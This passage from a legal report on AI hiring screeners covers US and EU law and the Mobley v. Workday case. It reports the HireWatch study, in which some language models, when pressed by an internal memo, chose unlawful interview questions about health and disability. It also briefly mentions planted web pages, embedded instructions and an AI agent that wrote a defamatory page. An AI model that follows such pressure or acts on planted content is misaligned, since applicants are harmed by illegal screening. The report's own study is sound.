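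Disability law has no comparable sentence about the internet. Before making an offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can do the job's tasks, but not whether she has a disability or how severe it is. The statute bars inquiries "of a job applicant", and an employer could argue that typing her name into a search engine isn't asking her anything. The EEOC has long held that employers can't avoid the ban by questioning third parties, such as a former boss. Searching for "Harrowell sick leave" looks like the same evasion. A general search that happens to turn up an epilepsy support group is much harder to classify.

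Federal guidance on social media in hiring is limited. At the meeting recorded in *Social Media in the Workplace* (EEOC, 2014), EEOC lawyer Carol Miaskoff said the discrimination laws apply whatever technology an employer uses. She also mentioned that two days earlier the EEOC and the FTC had published joint advice on background checks, telling employers not to single people out for social-media checks because of a protected trait. A screener that checks every applicant easily complies with this advice. Commissioner Victoria Lipnic said the meeting did not mean new guidance was coming, and that anything the EEOC issued would be out of date within a week.

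### HireWatch

Some of these rules restrict what an employer may ask, so researchers can test whether models follow them. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) wrote 200 interview questions, classed 50 of them as unlawful under federal law, and had 18 models choose 25 for a given job. A model choosing at random would pick unlawful questions 25% of the time.

Nine American lawyers checked the question bank. For 48 of the 50 unlawful questions, at least two of three lawyers agreed with the label. They disagreed mainly over whether a question broke the law by itself or was only evidence of a discriminatory motive. Eleven of the 50 concern religion, where the law mostly forbids using the answer rather than asking the question, so "unlawful" is a little too strong for part of the bank.

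Given only a job title, its duties and its working conditions, none of the models averaged more than 6.6% unlawful questions. Nghiem and colleagues then added one of four memos. In the first, a hiring manager asked for questions about applicants' home life and health. In the second, a senior executive who knew about the guidelines wanted them set aside. The third was an internal policy listing personal areas that interviewers had to assess, and the fourth claimed that the company's insurer required staff to have no pre-existing conditions. The last two had the largest effects. With either one, the worst models chose unlawful questions more than 40% of the time.

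Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 0% with job duties alone to 63.4% with the policy memo, or about 16 of 25 questions. The researchers switched off its extended reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero throughout. OpenAI's newer models did much better than its older ones. Under the insurance memo, the rate fell from 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.6% for GPT-5.4. The study included about 100,000 trials.

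The policy memo also swayed human-resources professionals who did the same task. They chose unlawful questions 1.2% of the time when given only the job duties and 11.6% with the memo. Nine of the 18 models chose them more often than that. An instruction naming the relevant laws lowered the professionals' rate to 1.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across the four memos from 36.9% to 1.2%. Adding the text of the laws made almost no further difference, which suggests that the models had already learned the rules but had to be told to follow them.

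The most worrying result for web searches is that, under pressure, the models picked each question about disability or genetic information roughly three times as often as each one about race or colour. Disability and genetic information are the two subjects on which the law limits what employers may find out. A search agent given a similar company policy might plausibly start searching for applicants' health problems. Harrowell would never see such a search, whereas she would notice an interviewer asking about her heart.

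However, choosing interview questions from a list is a different task from writing searches, and the models in *HireWatch* seldom chose unlawful questions until a memo pushed them to. A search agent can learn of an applicant's family illness without any memo, just by opening too many pages. A low rate of unlawful interview questions therefore doesn't show that a model searches lawfully. A proper test would give agents a search tool and invented applicants, then count the queries about health and the medical facts that ended up in the file.

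### Redacting traits before scoring

An obvious precaution is to delete protected traits from the file before the evaluator model reads it. Fama advertises such a filter, and some employers have long had one person search and another decide. How much this helps depends partly on who removes the traits.

When an employer builds its own screener, redaction comes too late under the rules on learning protected traits, because the employer's search agent has already obtained the father's diagnosis, even if the evaluator never reads it. If an outside firm removes the diagnosis before sending its report, the employer may never acquire it. A recruiter who searches with a chatbot usually has no filter and reads whatever comes back.

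Redaction is better at preventing the use of a trait, provided it removes the trait. Software can change "treasurer of First Baptist Church" to "treasurer of a local charity", which keeps the bookkeeping experience but removes the religion. Harrowell's age is harder to hide. Her twenty years of running payroll mean she is at least about 40, and those years are her main qualification.

Studies of anonymised résumés have found the same problem. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that ordinary prose can still reveal an applicant's background after a recruiter has removed names and other identifying fields. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that software could recover gender from anonymised, gender-neutral German résumés written by AI, for every family of models tested. Web pages contain much more free text than résumés, so they probably reveal more.

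An evaluator doesn't necessarily use a trait just because software can recover it, so leakage is a reason to test a screener for discrimination but doesn't prove that it discriminates. *Beyond the Name* also warns that some audits create the bias they report. In 41,717 comparisons that forced models to choose between two résumés, one group appeared to succeed only 39% as often as another because of the format and order of the résumés.

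Karvonen and Marks instead found the patterns inside each model that corresponded to race and gender, and removed them while the model was running. This reduced bias to a minimal level, even with the realistic company details. The model can then read the whole file, so nobody has to decide which words to delete. But an employer that rents a model over the internet normally can't change its internals. The researchers also did this only for race and gender, and each other protected trait, such as religion or disability, would need the same work.

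Employers can check any of these methods by using Acquisti and Fong's design. They would take a real applicant's file, change the church to a secular club while keeping the applicant's job as treasurer, and compare the scores. Each version would need many runs, because a model like GPT-6 Luna reshuffles its top five even when the CVs stay the same. The test is cheap, and it measures how the trait affects the screener's scores even if the screener's summary doesn't mention it.

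## Mobley v. Workday and liability for discriminatory screening

An employer can test its own screener for discrimination, but Harrowell can't, because she has neither the software nor the other applicants' results. She would have to sue before she could ask for them. Derek Mobley has spent almost four years on such a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched American case about hiring software.

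Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. The features at issue compare applications with job postings or bring up past applicants. They don't search the web, but the case may help settle whether a screener's vendor is liable for discrimination, or only the employer that uses it.

### From one applicant to 15,000

Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday and been rejected each time. According to HR Dive, the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software was sending them.

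Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, employment agencies and unions. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, decided that Workday was not an employment agency because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claim proceed, as *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* notes.

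In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin repeated her reasoning on agency for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Mobley alleges that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than only applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". A vendor that scores applicants is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only stores their résumés. However, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and Workday can still try to show that employers made the decisions.

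The 2025 order let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday warned that this could include "hundreds of millions" of people, and Lin answered that widespread discrimination was no reason to leave them uninformed. She reasoned that the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them. Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations at this stage, and the order's only direct effect was to send out notices. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In July 2025 Lin refused to exclude people HiredScore had screened, although Workday bought that company only after Mobley sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).

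### The order of 22 June 2026

Three more plaintiffs joined Mobley and added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some of them live outside the state. In March 2026 Lin dismissed those claims for lack of a link to California but let the plaintiffs try again. They then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin found this sufficient on 22 June.

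Judge Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court let job applicants sue a firm that did medical screening for employers. Under *Raines*, an agent is liable for its own actions, whether or not the employer is also liable. If other judges follow Lin, Harrowell could sue a California vendor under California law wherever she lives.

Lin also restored a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, had doubted that an application could reveal cancer or asthma, writing in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that "even AI can't figure that out. Yet." But a screener that reads the web could learn of an illness directly from an applicant's posts about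 her treatment. Filatova and colleagues' system counts a long employment gap against an applicant, which is close to what Hughes complains of.

Lin dismissed two other additions because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to make them, without deciding whether the claims were sound. One was FaithLinh Rowe's claim that the software discriminated against her as an Asian American. The other was the plaintiffs' claim that Workday was liable as an employer because it screens its own job applicants with the same tools.

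### What the plaintiffs have not proved

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent whole classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and also asked her to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

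Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications for most jobs fail, and both groups would have rejected many people even if the software were badly biased. Comparing rejection rates by age across the two groups would be much more informative, and the plaintiffs might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates.

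The plaintiffs will probably not be able to use Workday's own bias tests. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that lawyer-client confidentiality protected the test data, as Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday would probably lose that protection if it used the tests in its defence. Judge Lin is due to hear Workday's arguments against both the classes and the age group on 9 March 2027.

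### Who would answer under each set-up

An employer is responsible for the selection methods it uses, including those it buys. The outside company's position depends on how much of the hiring work it has taken over:

| Set-up | Discrimination claim against the employer | Claim against the outside company |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's chatbot search | Possible, but one recruiter's searches may leave too few records to analyse | Weak. The maker of a general chatbot has not agreed to screen anyone |
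| Employer-built screener | Most direct, since the employer chose the sources and weights | Weak against the company that rents out the model |
| Vendor's profile and score | Possible | Possible on Lin's reasoning, if the score helps decide who advances |
| Background-check report | Possible | Possible in California under *Raines*. Weaker elsewhere if the firm reports findings and leaves the decision to the employer |

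An employer that builds its own screener mostly escapes the FCRA, but has no such escape from discrimination law.

### How a disparate-impact claim works

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that works as well and does less harm.

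Suppose a large employer's screener reads 1,000 applications from men and 500 from women. It forwards 300 of the men and 100 of the women, so the selection rates are 30% and 20%. The usual first check divides the lower rate by the higher:

20% ÷ 30% = 67%

The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines of 1978 treat a ratio of selection rates below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The gap here is unlikely to be due to chance. If sex made no difference, the screener would have forwarded about 133 women. It forwarded 33 fewer, a shortfall of about four standard deviations. Courts usually start to treat a shortfall as statistically significant at two or three.

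A small employer's figures rarely provide such strong evidence. Filatova and colleagues' system forwarded 10 of 64 applicants. If it had picked 7 of 40 men and 3 of 24 women, the women's selection rate would be 71% of the men's, but giving one man's place to a woman would make the women's rate higher. Such small samples are one reason plaintiffs prefer to sue a vendor whose software has screened millions of people.

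The applicant must also tie the gap to a particular practice, such as deducting points for accusations found online. This is hard when a model combines hundreds of features into one score. But Title VII lets applicants challenge the whole process as one practice if they can show that its parts can't be separated.

In its defence, an employer hiring a payroll manager could easily show that honesty matters to the job, but it would have more trouble showing that an unverified blog post measures honesty. Harrowell could suggest that a person open the source before any accusation counts against an applicant, and the employer could object to the cost.

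An employer can defend itself against an age claim by showing that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age", which is easier than proving business necessity. The Supreme Court put the burden of proving this defense on employers in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008).

### The Justice Department and the states

The federal government no longer supports the disparate-impact doctrine as courts have applied it. On 30 September 2025, the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026 in a legal opinion requested by the EEOC, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*.

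Its central argument concerns incentives. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may start choosing people by race to even them out, which is itself discrimination. The example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), about a fire department in New Haven that threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The opinion concludes that government pressure to act this way is unconstitutional, and that disparate impact can survive only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. It therefore proposes three limits:

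- Selection methods, including background checks and aptitude tests, are presumptively related to the job, and only practices with no plausible connection to it can create liability.
- Applicants must allege from the start, and later prove, that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- Applicants must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, including on cost.

Under the first limit, an employer would hardly ever have to justify a web-reading screener.

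The worry about incentives is serious, and the Supreme Court said in 2015 that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. But the first limit, a presumption in the employer's favour, fits badly with the statute. In 1989 the Court had left workers with the burden of persuasion on business justification, and in 1991 Congress changed the law to make employers "demonstrate" business necessity. The presumption would largely undo that change. The opinion also lists high-school graduation requirements among the presumptively job-related methods, but the Court struck down such a requirement, along with a general intelligence test, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that created the doctrine.

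Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. Their summary appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

The attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded on 17 September 2026 with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance calls disparate impact a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and says that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. It accepts that the needs of a particular business can justify unequal results in hiring.

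Both documents say that the doctrine can "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination. The Justice Department would limit it to that use, while the attorneys general say it also removes barriers that nobody intended. The difference matters for software because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone at the employer or the vendor wanting it to. On the Justice Department's reading, proof of such accidental bias would not be enough for liability.

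Neither document binds a court. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and the states' guidance says it creates no new obligations. Private applicants can therefore still bring federal claims, and several states have written disparate impact into their own laws. Under Texas's AI law, by contrast, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate, as the National Law Review notes.

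The EEOC is also preparing to drop the Uniform Guidelines. It has sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* points out that claims would survive without them and that employers would lose a familiar way of checking their own practices. An employer that stopped testing because of the change could face a private lawsuit with no evidence to offer.

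The Justice Department's opinion is directed at claims like the *Mobley* plaintiffs' race and sex claims under Title VII. A footnote leaves age claims aside because age classifications don't receive the same constitutional scrutiny as racial ones.

### Self-preference as age discrimination

A screener that scores AI-written résumés higher does so for every applicant, so any discrimination claim would have to allege disparate impact. It would succeed only if a protected group used AI writing tools less than other applicants.

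The best evidence of a difference concerns age. In a survey in early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 41% of those aged 30 to 49, 25% of those aged 50 to 64 and 10% of those over 65. The gap may have narrowed since, and not everyone who has used a chatbot has used one to write a résumé.

A difference in use between men and women is harder to find now. Early surveys showed men using these tools more, but OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names had risen from 37% to 52% in about 18 months. People who learned English as adults have an obvious reason to use AI for writing, so the bias might help many immigrants. There seem to be no good figures for applicants with disabilities. A chatbot could greatly help someone with dyslexia but be useless to someone whose screen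 reader can't work with it.

Even the age gap produces a smaller disparity than one might expect. It follows a simple formula:

gap in shortlist rates = gap in AI use × advantage from using AI

Suppose everyone who had used ChatGPT wrote their résumé with it, an assumption that exaggerates the problem. The share who have used it is 33 points higher among people under 30 than among those aged 50 to 64. On the mildest reading of Xu and colleagues' simulation, AI-written summaries reached the shortlist 44% of the time and applicants' own summaries 36%. Multiplying that 8-point advantage by the 33-point difference in use gives a gap of 2.6 points between the age groups' shortlisting rates. The younger group's rate would be 40.6% and the older group's 38.0%, or 94% of the younger group's.

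The other three readings of Xu's figures give ratios of 86%, 82% and 56%, so only the most extreme falls below the 80% line. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age, but the line is a useful yardstick. The age statute protects everyone aged 40 or over, and comparing all of them with all younger applicants would shrink the gap further. A gap of 2.6 points would become statistically significant with about 2,600 applicants in each group, which a large vendor has but a firm hiring one payroll manager does not.

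An employer would also argue that anyone can use a free chatbot, so older applicants who don't are making a choice. Some courts have rejected impact claims when workers could easily comply with the rule they challenged. Harrowell could answer that no employer told her its software favored AI prose. The employer would then have to defend that preference as a reasonable factor other than age. It could argue that clear writing matters, but this would be unconvincing if its model favored AI text that people judged no better than human text. The argument would be even weaker if the employer knew of the problem and never added even a one-line instruction to reduce it.

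### Whether rejected applicants can bring age claims

In much of the country, Harrowell might not get that far. Impact claims rest on a section of the age statute that forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. Two federal appeals courts have read "employees" as excluding outside applicants, and their rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin, Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The more recent case, *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), involved a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a job that called for no more than seven years' experience. The argument for covering applicants is that the section says "any individual", and that it would be odd for a law against age discrimination to protect employees better than job seekers.

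In March 2026 Lin took the second view. Workday had argued that Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants, but Lin wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, according to HR Dive. Workday also argued, as Chang (2026) records, that *Loper Bright* had undermined an earlier Californian ruling that favored applicants and deferred to the EEOC's interpretation, but Lin was not persuaded.

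In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, so the appeals court for the western states may not consider it for years. Harrowell probably has no federal disparate-impact claim over her age if she lives in Chicago, but for now she has one if she lives in San Francisco.

### A planted page unrelated to any protected trait

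The story that Harrowell stole from a former employer doesn't involve her religion, sex or age. If an employer believes it and rejects her, she probably has no discrimination claim. Title VII doesn't require employers to be accurate or fair, and courts regularly rule for employers who honestly believed something false. She would need to rely on defamation law or the FCRA instead.

The answer changes if the employer treats similar stories differently. An employer that asked men to explain an accusation but rejected women without asking would be discriminating by sex, even if each accusation were equally false.

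A disparate impact claim is also conceivable, but one false page about one person can't support it. The applicant would have to show that the screener's use of online accusations hurts a protected group more than others. She could most plausibly do so by pointing to mistaken identity. In the 2000 census, just 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, so a careless search agent may attach other people's wrongdoing to Hispanic applicants more often. An applicant named Maria Garcia might therefore have an impact claim if the screener confused her with someone else, even though Harrowell has none over the false page.

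### A page written out of bias

Suppose the anonymous author invented the theft because he hates Harrowell's church, and the employer neither shares his prejudice nor knows about it. Harrowell would have to persuade a court to attribute the author's motive to the employer.

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether an employer is liable when an unbiased manager fires someone based on information from biased supervisors. Vincent Staub, a hospital technician, was also an army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented the time this took. One gave him a disciplinary warning that he said was unfounded, and the other reported that he had broken its terms. A human-resources executive with no hostility towards the army relied on the warning and the report and fired him. The Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor's act is motivated by unlawful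 bias, is intended to cause a dismissal or other adverse action, and is a proximate cause of that action. The executive's own review did not automatically protect the hospital. The case concerned a law protecting members of the armed forces, but the Court noted that its wording was very similar to Title VII's.

The anonymous author may meet the conditions about motive and intention, and his page may well cause the rejection. But the Court attributed the supervisors' bias to the hospital because they were its agents, and the author isn't the employer's agent, so *Staub* probably doesn't help Harrowell. *Staub* would be even harder to apply if an AI agent had written the page, as in Shambaugh's case, since there might be no human motive to attribute.

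The applicant's case is stronger if the person who wrote the page works for the company that is hiring. A payroll supervisor who wanted to keep a churchgoer off his team, and planted the page for the screener to find, would be much more like the supervisors in Staub. The employer could still argue that he was acting outside his job when he wrote a private blog at night.

*Staub* left open whether an employer is liable when the biased person is an ordinary co-worker. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), the federal appeals court in New York extended liability to an employer that carelessly acts on a co-worker's lies. Andrea Vasquez had complained of sexual harassment. The man she accused gave their employer doctored messages that seemed to show a willing relationship, and the employer fired her without looking at her phone. The court reasoned that the employer knew, or should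 have known, that he had a retaliatory motive.

Nobody seems to have applied this reasoning to a stranger's web page, and doing so would be a considerable stretch because an employer has no control over strangers. The strongest case would involve a page that accused Harrowell of theft and was full of insults about her faith. A recruiter who read the page would see at once why its author might be lying, but a screener might pass on only "accused of theft". The employer could say that no person there knew of the bias. Harrowell would reply that the employer's own software had read every word, and that the employer should have known what was on a page it had used to reject her.

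## Newer rules on automated hiring in US states and Europe

Harrowell probably has no discrimination claim over the planted page, and if the employer built its own screener, the FCRA gives her no right to notice or to dispute the story. Newer rules in several American states, New York City and the European Union could fill some of these gaps. How much they help depends on whether they cover screeners that read the web, whether the employer must tell her that it used online sources, whether she can see and correct what the screener found, and who enforces the rules.

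### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act drops the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, and mostly requires employers to tell people about automated decisions and to reconsider some of them on request.

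The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a hiring decision and affects the result. This clearly includes Filatova and colleagues' screener and a vendor's match score. However, the act excludes tools that only summarise information for a person to review, without producing a score, ranking, recommendation or other influential inference. A "red flag" is probably a classification, which the act covers. A plain sentence telling the recruiter that a blog accuses Harrowell of theft might not be covered, although it could damage her chances just as much.

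The act also excludes some chatbots, but only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended them for decisions like hiring and their usage policies forbid such use. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 banned it, while Google's policy allowed supervised employment decisions. Harrowell might therefore have fewer rights against a recruiter who broke OpenAI's rules than against one who followed Google's. But a recruiter who asks a chatbot whether to interview her clearly intends to use it for hiring, so a court could find that the exclusion does not apply.

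An employer has to announce that it uses a covered tool, but a prominent link on the application page is enough, and the notice need not mention web searches. If it rejects Harrowell, it has 30 days to describe the tool's role and explain how she can request more information, including the "sources of personal data used". It is unclear whether "public websites" would suffice or whether the employer must name the blog. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft of the implementing rules, would have required employers to disclose the main reasons for a rejection, any score among those reasons, and the personal data behind it. The department has since revised the rules.

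Harrowell can ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The act uses the definition of personal data in Colorado's privacy law, which appears to exclude government records and information that people have made public themselves. An anonymous author published the page about Harrowell, so it probably counts as personal data. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the relevant primary evidence available, which ought to include the blog, and must not simply default to the software's output.

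Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court, unless it broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

According to Staney's (2026) newsletter for recruiters, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. If a recruiter sees a score before or while deciding, the score is presumed to have influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter studied other substantial information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Employers have 15 days to answer a request for more information and 45 days to complete a human review, which must be done without AI assistance.

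It is unclear whether Colorado can enforce the act from January. Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. But *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the order of 27 April as blocking the 2024 act, which the new act replaces.

### California

California has two sets of rules. One set, the civil-rights regulations in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The regulations give analysing applicant data from third parties as an example, so they cover screeners that read the web and probably also a recruiter's chatbot search.

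These regulations help Harrowell mainly if she sues for discrimination. They don't give her notice or a right to correct anything. According to Seyfarth, they make an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims and extend the time employers must keep data from automated systems to four years. Those records would be useful if the screener marked her down for her church, because they might show that it had read the church's website.

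The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's act. The state's regulations apply only to larger businesses, such as those with more than about $28 million in annual revenue, and only where software substantially replaces human judgement. They don't cover a tool if a person who knows how to interpret its output reviews that output along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

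These rules could apply to Filatova and colleagues' system for some applicants but not others. A recruiter reviews the top ten applicants but normally not the rest. If Harrowell ranks 40th, the employer has probably rejected her using software alone, so the rules would apply to her.

She would then get advance notice of the categories of information that affect the output, and she could later ask how the software processed her information and what it produced. The rules often also require an opt-out or a human appeal. Employers are exempt from that requirement if they use the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A risk penalty for an online rumour doesn't fit that exemption very well.

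The privacy regulations don't mention correction, though California's underlying privacy act gives people a general right to it. That right may not cover the planted page, because the act excludes information that a business reasonably believes is lawfully available to the public from "widely distributed media", which might include an open blog. Harrowell could answer that a defamatory page isn't lawfully available, but the employer would only need a reasonable belief that it was. The act also largely exempts activities that the FCRA regulates, so an applicant who persuades a court that a match score is a consumer report may lose some of her California privacy rights.

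### Illinois and New York City

From 1 January 2026, the amended Illinois Human Rights Act requires notice of AI use and prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The amendment's definition of AI covers all four set-ups wherever a model generates the content. The amendment covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, which could matter to Harrowell if she lives in Chicago, because federal courts there don't let rejected applicants bring disparate-impact claims over age.

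Like the federal statute, the Illinois provision refers to discrimination against "employees", so an employer could again argue that applicants aren't covered. That argument would be weaker in Illinois because the same sentence lists recruitment and hiring. People can complain to the Illinois Department of Human Rights and, in many cases, go to court, but the amendment gives applicants no right to see or correct what a screener found.

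New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to notify candidates, get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of it, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers must also disclose the type and source of the data the tool collects, on their websites or in reply to a written request. An employer whose screener reads the open web would therefore have to list the web as a source, but the law gives candidates no right to correct the data.

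The city's rules narrow the law considerably. They cover a score, classification or recommendation only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet any of these conditions, and an employer publishes nothing if it decides that its tool does not. This makes violations hard to spot.

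In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's consumer agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. Applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. This undermines enforcement because the agency waits for complaints.

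The agency promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026). There seems to be no public record of a penalty against any employer since the audit, so it is too early to say enforcement has improved.

### What a bias audit would miss

New York's audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, using much the same ratio of selection rates as the first check in a disparate-impact case. Suppose an employer's screener reads 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women and forwards everyone above a fixed score. Harrowell would pass if the planted page did not exist. The last row shows a case in which false pages also knock out 20 more women and 20 men.

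| | Men forwarded | Women forwarded | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted pages | 300 | 292 | 97.3% |
| One page about Harrowell | 300 | 291 | 97.0% |
| Pages about 41 applicants | 280 | 271 | 96.8% |

The numbers are made up. The tool has wrongly rejected 41 people, and the ratio has moved by half a percentage point. The tool would comfortably pass the 80% test in every row. This kind of audit can detect false information only if the errors affect one group more than others, as mistaken identity might for people with common Hispanic surnames. It would also miss discrimination over Harrowell's age or church, because the city's audits don't cover age or religion.

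A different audit could find the problem by checking a random sample of the accusations that lowered applicants' scores. The auditor would open each source and count how many accusations had reasonable support. This might show, for example, that 30 of 200 accusations each rested on a single anonymous page, which a comparison between men and women could not reveal. None of the American rules clearly requires such a test.

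### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies software for recruiting and selecting candidates as "high-risk", as DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains. This includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers both a screener an employer builds and a score a vendor supplies. A company that changes a general-purpose chatbot's intended purpose to evaluating applicants can take on the duties of a developer, though a recruiter's use of a chatbot does not by itself make it high-risk.

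These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, so that standards and support would be ready. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

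If Harrowell applies for a job at the American company's Dublin office in 2028, the employer must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist the decision. It does not have to tell her that the system read the web. If the decision significantly affects her, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the act gives her no right to correct those elements. National authorities enforce the act and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties.

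The act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their output by exploiting weaknesses, a technical requirement that none of the American rules matches. An embedded instruction is an obvious case. It is less clear that the requirement covers a planted page containing only a lie, because the model reads the page as intended and then treats the lie as true. Still, some models in Chen and colleagues' tests resisted false claims much better than others, so a regulator could reasonably ask why a vendor had chosen a weak one.

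### European data-protection rights

Most of Harrowell's European rights apply now rather than from 2027. They come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers any organisation within its scope that uses software to process information about an identifiable person. It has no general exception for information that is already public. It therefore covers all four set-ups, including a recruiter's chatbot search, and would cover Harrowell's application in Dublin even if she lived in Ohio.

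An employer that collects information about her from another source must normally tell her within a month what kinds of data it has, where they came from, and whether the source was public. She can then ask for a copy. If she disputes the theft story, she can have the employer stop using it while it checks, and the employer must correct or delete it if it is inaccurate. The employer must also pass the correction on to anyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. These rights resemble those under the FCRA but don't depend on whether anyone counts as a consumer reporting agency.

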